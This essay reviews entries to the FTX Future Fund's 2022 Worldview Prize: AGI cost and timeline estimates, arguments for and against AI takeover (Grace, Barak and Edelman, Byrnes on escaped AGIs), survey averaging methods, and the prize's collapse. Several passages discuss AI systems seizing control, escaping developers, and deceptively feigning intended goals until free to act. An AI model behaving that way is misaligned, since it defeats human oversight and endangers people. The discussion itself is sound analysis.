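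They expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times more cost-effective by 2043. Electricity would add to the cost, since a million H100s would use about $100,000 worth an hour. AGI could therefore cost $25 an hour only if it needed no more than about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave a probability of about 10% to each of ten possible requirements, from 100,000 times the brain's computation down to one ten-thousandth of it. Only the lowest two would meet the $25 limit, so they put the chance of meeting it at 20%, then lowered it to 16% to account for their uncertainty about chips.

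Cannell's human row came from the same kind of calculation, a brain's speed multiplied by its years of learning. He got 10^25 operations, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got about 10^30, or up to 10^35 by another method. Cannell's figure implied that developers could already afford to train an AGI, but if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right, training would have cost at least $700 billion in 2023. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* went further than Cannell and concluded that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, partly because the brain has about 100 trillion synapses but stores no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information.

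There is good reason to doubt the multiplication by 1,000, because simulating a machine in detail can take far more computation than the useful work the machine does. For example, accurately simulating a single transistor takes a modern computer many thousands of operations, though the transistor only switches on and off.

### Does a long chain always give too low an answer?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected readers to distrust their method, and wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their ten estimates is about 58%, which sounds moderate. To reach Beckstead's 20%, it would have had to be 85%.

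The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. Estimating such probabilities is hard because success at one step is often evidence about the rest. For example, a project might have ten steps in a world where technology is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if technology is easy and 30% if it is hard. Considered on its own, then, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is half of 0.9^10 plus half of 0.3^10, or 17%, which is nearly thirty times higher. The correct probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second, 84% for the third and nearly 90% after that, because each success makes it more likely that technology is easy.

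A chain can also leave out alternative routes to the same end. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both mistakes. They kept their steps general, so that no particular design had to work. They also raised their estimates for chip production and chip efficiency well above what they would otherwise have given, because they expected a world close to AGI to invest heavily in both. They lowered their estimates for some later steps because a country that saw a rival about to build AGI might go to war, and voters frightened by the prospect might demand regulation.

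However, they did not do this consistently. They said the algorithms in the first step would "definitely" involve massive progress in learning from few examples and massive parallel training across jobs. Those advances are a large part of what the learning step requires, yet they gave that step only a 40% chance.

The cost step has a bigger problem. It assumes that people have already invented AGI and found a quick way to train it, but the 16% estimate doesn't account for how much less likely that makes the expensive possibilities. Researchers develop AI by building systems and testing them. If AGI needed 100,000 brains' worth of computation, nobody could have afforded the experiments, and the first two steps would almost certainly have failed. Six of their ten possibilities have AGI needing at least as much computation as a brain. Without those six, two of the remaining four are cheap enough,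 and the cost step rises from 16% to about 50%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the row about war. He thought the 70% only measured how much the authors lowered their estimate when they took the possibility of war into account. He saw war as one reason to expect AGI later, and thought a fair list would also include reasons to expect it earlier. He agreed that disruptions usually slow technology down, but said they also make the future less certain, which should raise a very small probability.

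Christiano also used driving to test Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain's computation. He thought people use more than 1% of their brains to drive, since vision alone takes up a large area. By the paper's numbers, 1% of a brain does 10^18 to 10^19 operations a second, as much as 1,000 to 10,000 H100s. No self-driving car carries close to that much computing power. Either the figure for the brain is much too high, or software can do the same work with far less computation, and both would make AGI cheaper.

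This argument has become stronger since 2023, because driverless cars now work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used driving as evidence of how slowly AI masters ordinary jobs. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had spent 14 years on the problem without matching human drivers, and many investors were giving up. But they added that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. By late 2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, while its rival Cruise, whose cars one of the two had ridden in regularly, had closed its service. Most professional drivers still have their jobs, and AGI could still arrive before driverless cars become common, as Cannell said it might.

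Progress in walking counts more clearly against the paper. It described robots under neural-network control as slow and prone to tripping on flat floors, but within two years developers were using neural networks to make humanoid robots run and turn somersaults. Radiology, however, supports the paper. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. The paper's explanation was that the job includes discussing findings with other doctors and recognising rare conditions after seeing one example, and that software that works in one hospital may fail in another.

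The cost estimate has proved the least accurate. AI companies already sell models that do hours of skilled programming for a few dollars, sixteen years before the deadline and with chips only a few years newer than the H100. The same models are also evidence against the learning step, since they learned much of their skill by practising on huge numbers of computerised tasks in parallel. But programming is unusually well suited to that kind of practice, and the paper's standard covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work. Even an AI that wrote well-cited scientific papers would fail that standard if it cost too much to run.

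If the cost step rises to 50% and the learning step to, say, 80%, the chain gives 2.5% instead of 0.4%, which is six times as high but still below the 3% at which the Future Fund would have paid $1.5 million. Much of the remaining gap comes from the definition of AGI. Beckstead thought that AI which automated only science and technology would probably count, and such an AI might not need large numbers of robots or an enormous expansion of chip factories. Without those two steps, the revised chain gives 9%. Removing the five possible derailments as well would raise it to 24%, slightly above Beckstead's own figure, but a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, could set the work back by years.

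## What did the entries say about the chance of catastrophe?

The entries about misalignment risk assumed AGI would be built and addressed whether people would keep control of it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote the one with the most votes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the usual argument for catastrophe in three steps and looked for flaws in each.

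1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes. Companies will want such systems because they are useful, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it.
2. The outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people want, and most other goals would give it a reason to take resources that people need.
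3. Systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by slowly accumulating money and influence.

Grace's essay is dated 31 August 2022, more than three weeks before the Fund announced the prize, but LessWrong's list of entries dates her post there to 14 October. The Fund accepted only work published after the announcement, so the most popular entry may not have been eligible. Grace was preparing reference pages on arguments about AI risk, and warned that she had not yet read everything others had written.

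### Would AI systems have dangerous goals?

Grace thought the word "goal-directed" blurred the difference between perfect utility maximisers and real systems. A perfect utility maximiser always takes the action that best serves a fixed set of preferences, which gives it a reason to want control of almost everything. Someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes could both be happy with red cubes, but they become rivals if there is only enough energy for one project. But no physical system can do the computation that perfect maximisation requires. Real systems fall somewhere between a thermostat and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace imagined a household robot made of a vast number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to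 get houses tidied.

Some people expect such systems to turn themselves into maximisers, because a system with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards and so has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replied that the attempt might fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It might notice a problem with oranges and pears and decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still be circular.

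She also doubted that customers would want maximisers. If these machines tend to cause harm when their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose something less single-minded, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A commenter answered that competition would favour maximisers, since an AI that behaves like the best possible investor will make more money than one that behaves like a human investor. In one of the futures Grace described, demand was mostly for systems like GPT-3, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. The market has since moved some way in the commenter's direction, and AI companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, though these agents could still be far from maximisers.

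Grace argued that an AI's goals might not be bad, because "human values" cover a range, with people disagreeing even after careful thought. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than a stranger in charge. The usual reply is that value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that a machine whose goals left out boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace compared this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but a neural network trained on photographs almost never does. She showed eight computer-generated faces, all with noses. Machine learning makes small errors everywhere, and she saw no reason to think that small errors in values would be disastrous.

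The comparison with faces has a serious limit, because a machine's values are harder to check than a face, which anyone can judge at a glance. Another commenter pointed out that the machine also has to infer those values from behaviour that includes people's mistakes. Grace herself made an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act. Such a system's real values could be almost anything. Today's language models can describe human values very well, which supports her view that machines can learn them, but a deceptive system would give the same descriptions.

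Even a machine with bad values might have no use for the universe's resources if its goals were short-term. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game should not spend that time raising money for better chess lessons.

### Could they overpower humanity?

The third step usually relies on the idea that humans rule other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace thought this was mostly wrong, and compared a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from living among millions of people who cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. We should therefore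 not expect a machine slightly smarter than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

She added that intelligence does not seem to give people much advantage over each other. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence. An AI may also lack property, a vote, wages and people's trust. Taking over the world would also require a lot of effort and resources. As an example, Grace said she wanted some good romance in her life. World domination would help with that if it required neither, but it would be an absurd way to pursue it.

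These points are strongest when applied to a single machine slightly smarter than a person. Software can be copied, and a hundred thousand copies working together would be more like the Manhattan Project than like one von Neumann. Grace accepted that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, and that systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over. Her argument is therefore mostly about speed. If AI does only a small share of the world's thinking for several decades, people will have time to learn how to contain it.

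Grace's last objection was that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, but few people expect them to end the world. If the explanation is that corporations are made of people, or are not smart or consistent enough, Grace replied, then the argument about AI has to include those conditions. That is a fair demand, though not a very hard one to meet. A corporation needs the cooperation of its employees, who need food and a habitable planet. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not have that constraint.

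In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) went through Grace's objections one by one. They argued that existing work had already answered some of them and that the rest did not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Another reader tested the objections in the same way in *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments*. This reader found all three steps of the argument likely and said that the conclusion would change if any of them failed.

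Grace gave no probability. She concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern" but that she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Beckstead could have agreed with her completely and kept his estimate at 15%, in which case her entry, the most popular one, would not have qualified for the large prizes. To lower his estimate to 7%, her objections would have had to add a good deal to the doubts Carlsmith had already included.

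In the one later review on LessWrong, the reviewer still considered the essay among the clearest and most complete collections of arguments against AI risk, and found its outline of the basic case and its section on goal-directedness especially useful. AI Impacts later published a list of arguments for AI risk, each with selected counterarguments. One entry uses Grace's point about human disagreement to argue for risk instead. People who agree about what is good today might, with vastly more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic, so an AI with ordinary human values might not be safe either. The counterarguments are that human values may be fairly similar after long reflection, and that the same worry applies to anything that gives people more power.

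### An AI engineer or an AI chief executive?

Grace had noted that by the time superhuman agents exist, people will have powerful AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman made this their central argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They fully expected AI to surpass people in programming, hacking, design and at least parts of science. But they thought the contest that mattered was between AI systems with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems with short-term goals.

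Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a chess game, a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's or country's strategy is long-term, because nobody can confidently judge it until it has played out. They imagined one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share. In the second, the board might have to trust the AI chief executive blindly for years because no human could follow its plan, just as a chess program might sacrifice its queen for reasons spread over millions of possible continuations.

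They doubted that such plans would be much better than human ones. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, and beyond some point no one does better than the historical average. Business and politics involve many people whose behavior is hard to predict, so plans that depend on long chains of moves and countermoves should fail in the same way.

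As evidence, Barak and Edelman used test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored only about 0.85 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, companies would presumably recruit their leaders from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees, so ability may matter more as the job gets bigger. Barak and Edelman had also assumed, for the sake of argument, a machine far outside the human range, and a comparison among humans is weak evidence about such a machine.

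They also thought that long-term goals would be hard to instil by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for success. If the reward comes only at the end and any step can lead to a dead end, success becomes exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a system would get through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers would therefore train on short tasks, which need not produce long-term goals. For example, GPT-3 could make its later predictions very easy by writing "blah" repeatedly, though its first few predictions would be bad. It doesn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately rather than the total.

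Barak and Edelman argued that humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were so much better in several important fields that anyone using only short-term AI fell far behind. They thought such an advantage unlikely, partly because people might be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its goals.

A reader replied that an AI would need only one brilliant plan that worked, so the essay had to show that no such plan existed. Another objected to the distinction itself, because mathematicians pursue programmes that take decades while many politicians think only as far as the next election. Barak and Edelman raised another difficulty in a footnote about chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but once the programs became strong enough, the human no longer helped. Their argument relied on real-world strategy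 staying different from chess.

In 2022 they could say that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That premise has since weakened, because developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason and write software for hours. Most of that work is still short-term by their definition, since a test can show whether a program runs, but training has worked on longer tasks than their argument suggested it would.

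### Can good AGIs stop bad ones?

Barak and Edelman wanted safety researchers to pay more attention to prevention. For example, people might use AI tools to prove that important software is free of certain flaws, which would stop human hackers as well as hostile machines. Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which LessWrong's list dates to 25 October 2022, was much less optimistic about such defenses. Byrnes accepted for the sake of argument that some people would know how to keep an AGI under control. He argued that others might still build one carelessly, and that the controlled AGIs might not be able to stop it.

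An AGI that nobody controlled would have an advantage over people using a well-behaved AGI to defend against it. Starting a pandemic is easier than protecting everyone from one, and an attacker needs to find only one weak point that the defenders have missed. The owners of the well-behaved AGI would also have to obey the law, persuade governments and neighbours to cooperate, and decide how far to trust their own machine, all of which would cause delays that the uncontrolled AGI would not face.

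The risk grows with the number of developers. If twenty developers each have an independent 3% chance of losing control of an AGI, the chance that at least one of them does is 46%. So even if a typical AGI would be safe, the world might not be, unless it has good defences against an AGI that escapes. The defenders would probably start with far more money, computers and allies, and Grace's points about trust and property suggest that an escaped AGI would be at a further disadvantage. Byrnes's argument is strongest if a small, badly resourced attacker can do irreversible damage.

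### How Bates got 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist, thought that people who multiplied probabilities together, as Carlsmith had done, were handling their uncertainty badly. He made no new argument about AI itself. Bates asked readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises adapted to the Fund's question, and 42 responded. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

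| Stage, given AGI and the earlier stages | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
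| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The table includes the third row because the Fund's figure excluded deliberate misuse. The experts were more worried mainly because they gave people about a one in four chance of containing a misbehaving AGI (fifth row), while the whole group gave them more than two in five.

After arriving at 18.7%, Bates applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when there ought to be many. People estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several very uncertain quantities. A few extreme possibilities can make the average enormous, even if there is a good chance that we are alone. Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for the first stage, another's for the second and so on, then multiply the six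 answers. He repeated this 5,000 times.

About half the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. The results were lopsided because each risk was a product of probabilities, so a high answer could not make up for a low one. For example, four stages at 60% multiply to 13%. If the fifth is 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and even 100% at the next stage would leave it there.

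The ordinary average of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. Bates used a different average as his headline figure, the geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%. He concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be below the Fund's 3% threshold.

### Which average?

To find the geometric mean of odds, you turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the root (the square root for two forecasts, the cube root for three) and turn the result back into a probability. If two forecasters give 1% and 50%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, which multiply to 1/99. The square root is about 0.1, or odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%. The ordinary average is 25.5%, so the pessimist's forecast raises the geometric mean much less than it raises the ordinary average.

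There is a reasonable case for combining experts' forecasts in this way. An ordinary average barely changes if an optimist says 0.001% instead of 1%, though these are very different beliefs. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had written a guide recommending the method, and Toby Ord and others had disputed it. Linch Zhang, commenting on Bates's essay, thought the method was a good default for forecasters of similar skill but said Bates was far too confident that it was right here.

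A commenter called Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the prize, explained why the choice of average mattered. Suppose a bet gains you $80 if you win and loses you $20 if you don't, and you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You would lose $19 on average at 1% and gain $29 at 49%, so the bet is worth $5 to you. You would accept it if you used the ordinary average, 25%, but refuse it if you used the geometric mean of odds, which is again about 9%.

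Ross was right about the prize, because Beckstead had asked for fair betting odds. If the 5,000 results are possible worlds with their own levels of risk, as Bates described them, then the overall risk is their ordinary average. Another commenter noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the average, which is more than the headline figure for all the worlds together.

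The comments also showed how much the result depended on the stage of the calculation at which Bates took the average. The answers from his 42 respondents could support any of these numbers.

| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds of people's direct answers about the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each stage, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary average for each stage, then multiply | 9.7% |
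| Ordinary average of the 5,000 simulations | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the simulations, with extreme answers removed | about 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds of each person's own product | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulations | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds gives both 18.7% and 1.6% because it pulls the result towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. It turns 1% and 50% into 9%, and it turns 99% and 50% into 91%, well above their ordinary average of 74.5%. Most answers about single stages were high, so it raised their average, but most of the products were low, so it lowered theirs. The simulation had no effect on the ordinary average, though Bates said that the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from taking uncertainty seriously. A commenter predicted that the simulation's ordinary average would match the product of the six ordinary averages, and Bates checked and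 got 9.74%. The rest of the fall came from changing the type of average.

If Beckstead had adopted one of these figures as his own, the prize would have been $1.5 million for 1.6% and $500,000 for 7%, while 9.7% would have reached neither threshold. Almost every respondent had put the risk above 1.6%. In a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk, 44 people gave an estimate, and the lowest was 1.9%.

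Bates took the criticism well, saying that he had only a weak preference for his average and that a prize-winning argument about averages would be little better than sophistry. He cared about the spread. Suppose you buy a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learn that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all others 1%. Your overall risk hasn't changed, but the most useful thing you can do is find out who did the wiring. Similarly, he wanted funders to spend more on learning whether the world is a dangerous one, and above all whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI.

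That would be good advice if the simulation had found real differences between possible worlds, but it recorded disagreement between people. One person might say 50% because she thinks everything depends on a coin toss in 2040. Another might say 50% because he thinks alignment is either easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Research could greatly help the second person but not the first, yet the survey would show the same answer for both. Ross added that Future Fund staff already used ranges of values when they compared grants, so they might agree with Bates about uncertainty and still see no reason to change the 15%.

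### Mixing one person's answers with another's

A commenter on Bates's essay pointed out that the simulation treated people's answers to the different questions as independent, though they seemed to be correlated. Each respondent had estimated the later stages assuming the earlier ones had happened, so it makes sense to multiply one person's six answers together, but multiplying one person's second answer by someone else's third makes sense only if the answers are independent.

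Suppose half of a group answers 90% to each of two questions and the other half answers 10% to each. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 81% for the first half and 1% for the second, which average 41%. If answers are instead paired at random across the group, many pairs combine 90% with 10%, and the average product falls to 25%.

Bates had admitted that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but did not think the problem was fatal. His own survey suggests that it was significant. By the count he gave in the comments, ten respondents gave at least one stage a probability below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers. Five people gave 14 of them. Only 24% of the real respondents gave such a low answer, but when the same 19 answers are scattered at random, at least 37% of the simulated forecasts contain one. A few optimists therefore had far more influence on the simulation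 than their numbers justified. Leaving out the most extreme answers, as a reader suggested, raised the headline estimate to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that he had totally overlooked.

Several readers also questioned the structure of Carlsmith's model, in which everything has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. They thought it at least as natural to say that many things have to go right for humanity to avoid one. If six safeguards all have to hold and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the probability of disaster is 74%. Bates answered that he had searched for numerical models of AI risk and found only Carlsmith's, and that people who preferred a different structure should publish one. One reader suggested building several models and taking a weighted average of their results.

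Toby Pilditch tried to combine existing models of the risk in *AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, which he posted on 1 November 2022, two weeks after Bates's essay. In a later essay, Bates changed the structure of his model so that a solution to alignment and a catastrophe could arrive in either order. That change alone cut his estimate of the risk by about a third. His original essay later won a prize in the Open Philanthropy contest.

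Philosophers have since taken up the same question. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examined a model in which humanity has several layers of protection and disaster strikes only if all of them fail. Someone with no idea how reliable the layers are might give each a 50% chance of failing and multiply those chances together. Grossi argued that disaster is more likely than this guess suggests because of how the layers are related.

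## How did the prize end, and what were entrants owed?

The contest had about seven weeks left when FTX began to fail. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held a large share of its assets in FTT, a digital token created by FTX. If people lost confidence in FTX, the price of FTT would fall, and Alameda would be less able to pay its debts. FTX came under scrutiny after this report (Reynolds, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). On 6 November the head of Binance, a larger exchange, said his company would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. Alameda had been spending their deposits, so FTX could not pay them all and stopped withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy FTX but backed out the next day.

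The Fund's staff seem to have carried on as usual at first. Ramakrishnan posted the three outside entries on 5 November, three days after CoinDesk's report. But most of the Fund's money came from Bankman-Fried, whose fortune had fallen by nearly 94%, according to Reynolds, which would have left him less than $1 billion of his $16 billion. Reynolds thought he might be worth even less, because one prominent investor had just written its stake in FTX down to zero. Howcroft noted in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) that the Fund had announced its spending plans without disclosing an endowment. Entrants therefore had no way to check whether anyone had set the prize money aside.

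All five organisers of the prize resigned on Thursday 10 November. (Howcroft gives the date as 11 November, perhaps because it was already past midnight in London.) In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", and condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders. On 11 November FTX filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which holds off a company's creditors while a court supervises its assets. Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive. His replacement, John J. Ray III, had overseen the winding-up of the energy company Enron, and his first priority was to recover money for FTX's customers.

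### Did anyone cancel it?

Readers could not immediately tell what the letter meant for the prize, and one asked beneath it whether anybody would still evaluate the entries. Beckstead partly answered this in a note he added to the top of the original announcement. He wrote that he no longer worked for the Fund and was writing "purely in a personal capacity", but that he thought it "very unlikely" that entrants would get their prizes and was very sad about the disruption to them. The note is undated but mentions the bankruptcy filing, so he wrote it on or after 11 November.

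This was a forecast, and Beckstead no longer had the authority to cancel the prize. Nobody else seems to have formally cancelled it either, and the EA Forum page that collects the entries still describes it in the present tense. When the deadline passed on 23 December, the Fund had no staff left to read the essays. It never published the blog post in which it had promised to name the winners, and no entrant won anything.

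The Fund would have had trouble cancelling the contest under its own rules. FTX collapsed between 7 October, when the Fund's right to change the conditions ended, and 23 December, after which the Fund could change or discontinue the prizes.

The superforecaster panel could not keep the contest going either. The Fund had not yet announced any decisions for the panel to check, and it is unclear whether the panel had started reading entries. The Fund would also have had to pay anyone the panel recommended.

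### What the rules promised

The Fund had promised at least six prizes, worth $195,000 in all, but had kept final discretion over every award. Entrants also agreed that "FTX Philanthropy and its affiliates" would not be liable for any damages related to the contest or the prizes.

These terms would have defeated almost any claim to a particular prize. An entrant could not show that her essay would have moved Beckstead's estimate of misalignment risk from 15% to 7%, because only Beckstead could say so, and he had not read it for that purpose. But the Fund had promised at least six winners, and its power to choose them did not obviously allow it to choose none. Entrants could have argued that the Fund owed them a judged contest and a fair chance at the guaranteed money.

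Courts have sometimes put a value on such a chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks*, an English case from 1911, an actress reached the last fifty in a competition for twelve theatrical jobs, but the organiser did not give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final selection. Nobody could know whether she would have won, but a jury awarded her £100 and the Court of Appeal upheld the award.

The average entrant in the Worldview Prize had a much less valuable chance. The guaranteed money came to about $4,400 per known entry, and would have fallen to about $1,400 if the contest had finished and attracted as many entries as Open Philanthropy's did. The larger prizes would have added something to these figures, especially for the best essays. But few people would hire a lawyer over a few thousand dollars, particularly after accepting a clause that ruled out damages. An American court also probably would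 not have followed the English case.

The announcement also did not make clear who would have had to pay, so an entrant with a good claim might not have known where to send it. It referred to the Future Fund in some places and to an undefined "Sponsor" in others, while the liability clause protected FTX Philanthropy. FTX's representatives would not tell Howcroft whether the bankruptcy included the FTX Foundation.

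Entrants remained free to use their essays. Only winners had to give the organisers a licence to republish their work, and because that licence was non-exclusive, even winners could have published it elsewhere. When Open Philanthropy offered to run its own contest, the Future Fund's terms did not prevent people from entering the same work.

### Grants that never came, and grants that had to go back

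People the Fund had promised grants to had lost more than the entrants and had clearer claims. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, after the Fund approved a $158,000 grant for his fees and living costs. The fees were about £27,000 a year. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first bill at the end of term. When he read that FTX was collapsing, he did not realise at first that it would affect him. He told Howcroft that "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He could not find any, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

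Kettnaker had been counting on a specific sum that the Fund had agreed to give him. Prize entrants had only a chance of winning, and most would have received nothing even if FTX had prospered.

Those who had already received their grants worried instead that they might have to return them. The managers of a bankrupt company can demand the return of some payments it made before it failed, which lawyers call a clawback. This is meant to stop a failing company from paying a few favoured people at the expense of everyone else. Howcroft reported that payments made within 90 days before the filing could be clawed back. In FTX's case the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. American law also lets a bankrupt estate recover money that the company gave away in the previous two years, if it was insolvent at the time and didn't get fair value in return. The Fund had existed for less than nine months, so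 the two-year period covered all of its grants.

The Fund announced the Worldview Prize on 23 September, within the 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. If it had awarded $500,000 for an early entry in October, the winner might well have needed legal advice by the end of the year about whether they had to return the money. The Fund had paid no prizes, so entrants had nothing to give back.

On 5 February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who did not. FTX did not name the Future Fund in the request, which left grantees unsure whether it applied to them. One American student, who had received more than $150,000, was already trying to return it. Based on the numbers in online groups, the student believed that hundreds of others had received between $10,000 and $50,000.

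About a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted Mark Felger, a lawyer at Cozen O'Connor. None of the grantees he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. Felger said it was unclear how hard FTX would pursue the smaller sums, and many of the grantees planned to wait and see. They might have to wait until November 2024, because FTX had two years from its bankruptcy filing to bring claims.

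Universities had both money and reputations to protect. By Howcroft's count, the Fund had announced more than $13 million for university-linked research projects, and at least twenty researchers at leading universities had each received over $100,000. The University of Toronto decided to return its entire grant of nearly $500,000, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US500k*. Two other Ontario universities, Western and Ottawa, would not say whether they would keep theirs.

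The estate did recover money from effective altruist organisations. In December 2023 Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the group that runs the EA Forum, announced a settlement of about $27 million, equal to all the money it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

Grantees, unlike the entrants, also had to decide whether it was right to keep the money, whatever the law required. Some of it might have come from FTX's customers, many of whom had lost their savings. But a student who had already spent a grant on rent and tuition could not easily return it.

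### Who should be rescued first?

The reader who had asked whether anyone would evaluate the entries wanted another funder to take over, perhaps with smaller prizes, and had already asked Holden Karnofsky whether Open Philanthropy would. The reader thought the answers to the prize's questions mattered a great deal to how effective altruists spent their money.

Another commenter asked why the prize should come before the Fund's other obligations, since the Fund had also promised money to many projects of equal or greater merit. The commenter wanted any assets the Fund had left to be divided among everyone with a claim, in an open and fair settlement.

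This is a good principle for dividing the Fund's own money, but it does not settle how a new funder should spend its money. Open Philanthropy owed nothing to either group and could fund whichever projects it thought most useful. The first reader replied with roughly this case, arguing that the largest effective altruist funders needed to be persuaded that the chance of catastrophe, given AGI, was well above 35%. If Open Philanthropy already believed this, the reader argued, there was less need for a prize, but if it did not, the information would be very valuable.

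A third participant had some evidence about Open Philanthropy's views. In a survey the year before, four members of its staff had estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. They answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. The average was just over 35%, more than twice Beckstead's estimate, although the survey did not assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The spread matters more than the average, because moving someone from 6% to 50% takes evidence of almost 16 to 1, nearly as much as a pessimist needed to win $1.5 million from the Future Fund. Such a large disagreement among colleagues was a reason to keep paying for arguments.

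There was less reason to replace the prizes for early AGI. The same participant noted that Cotra's median date, about 2040, was only four years later than that of someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. A median of 2040 implies a better than even chance of AGI by 2043, which is already above the 45% that would have earned an entrant $500,000. Cotra would therefore have learned little from an essay written to persuade Beckstead that AGI was this likely.

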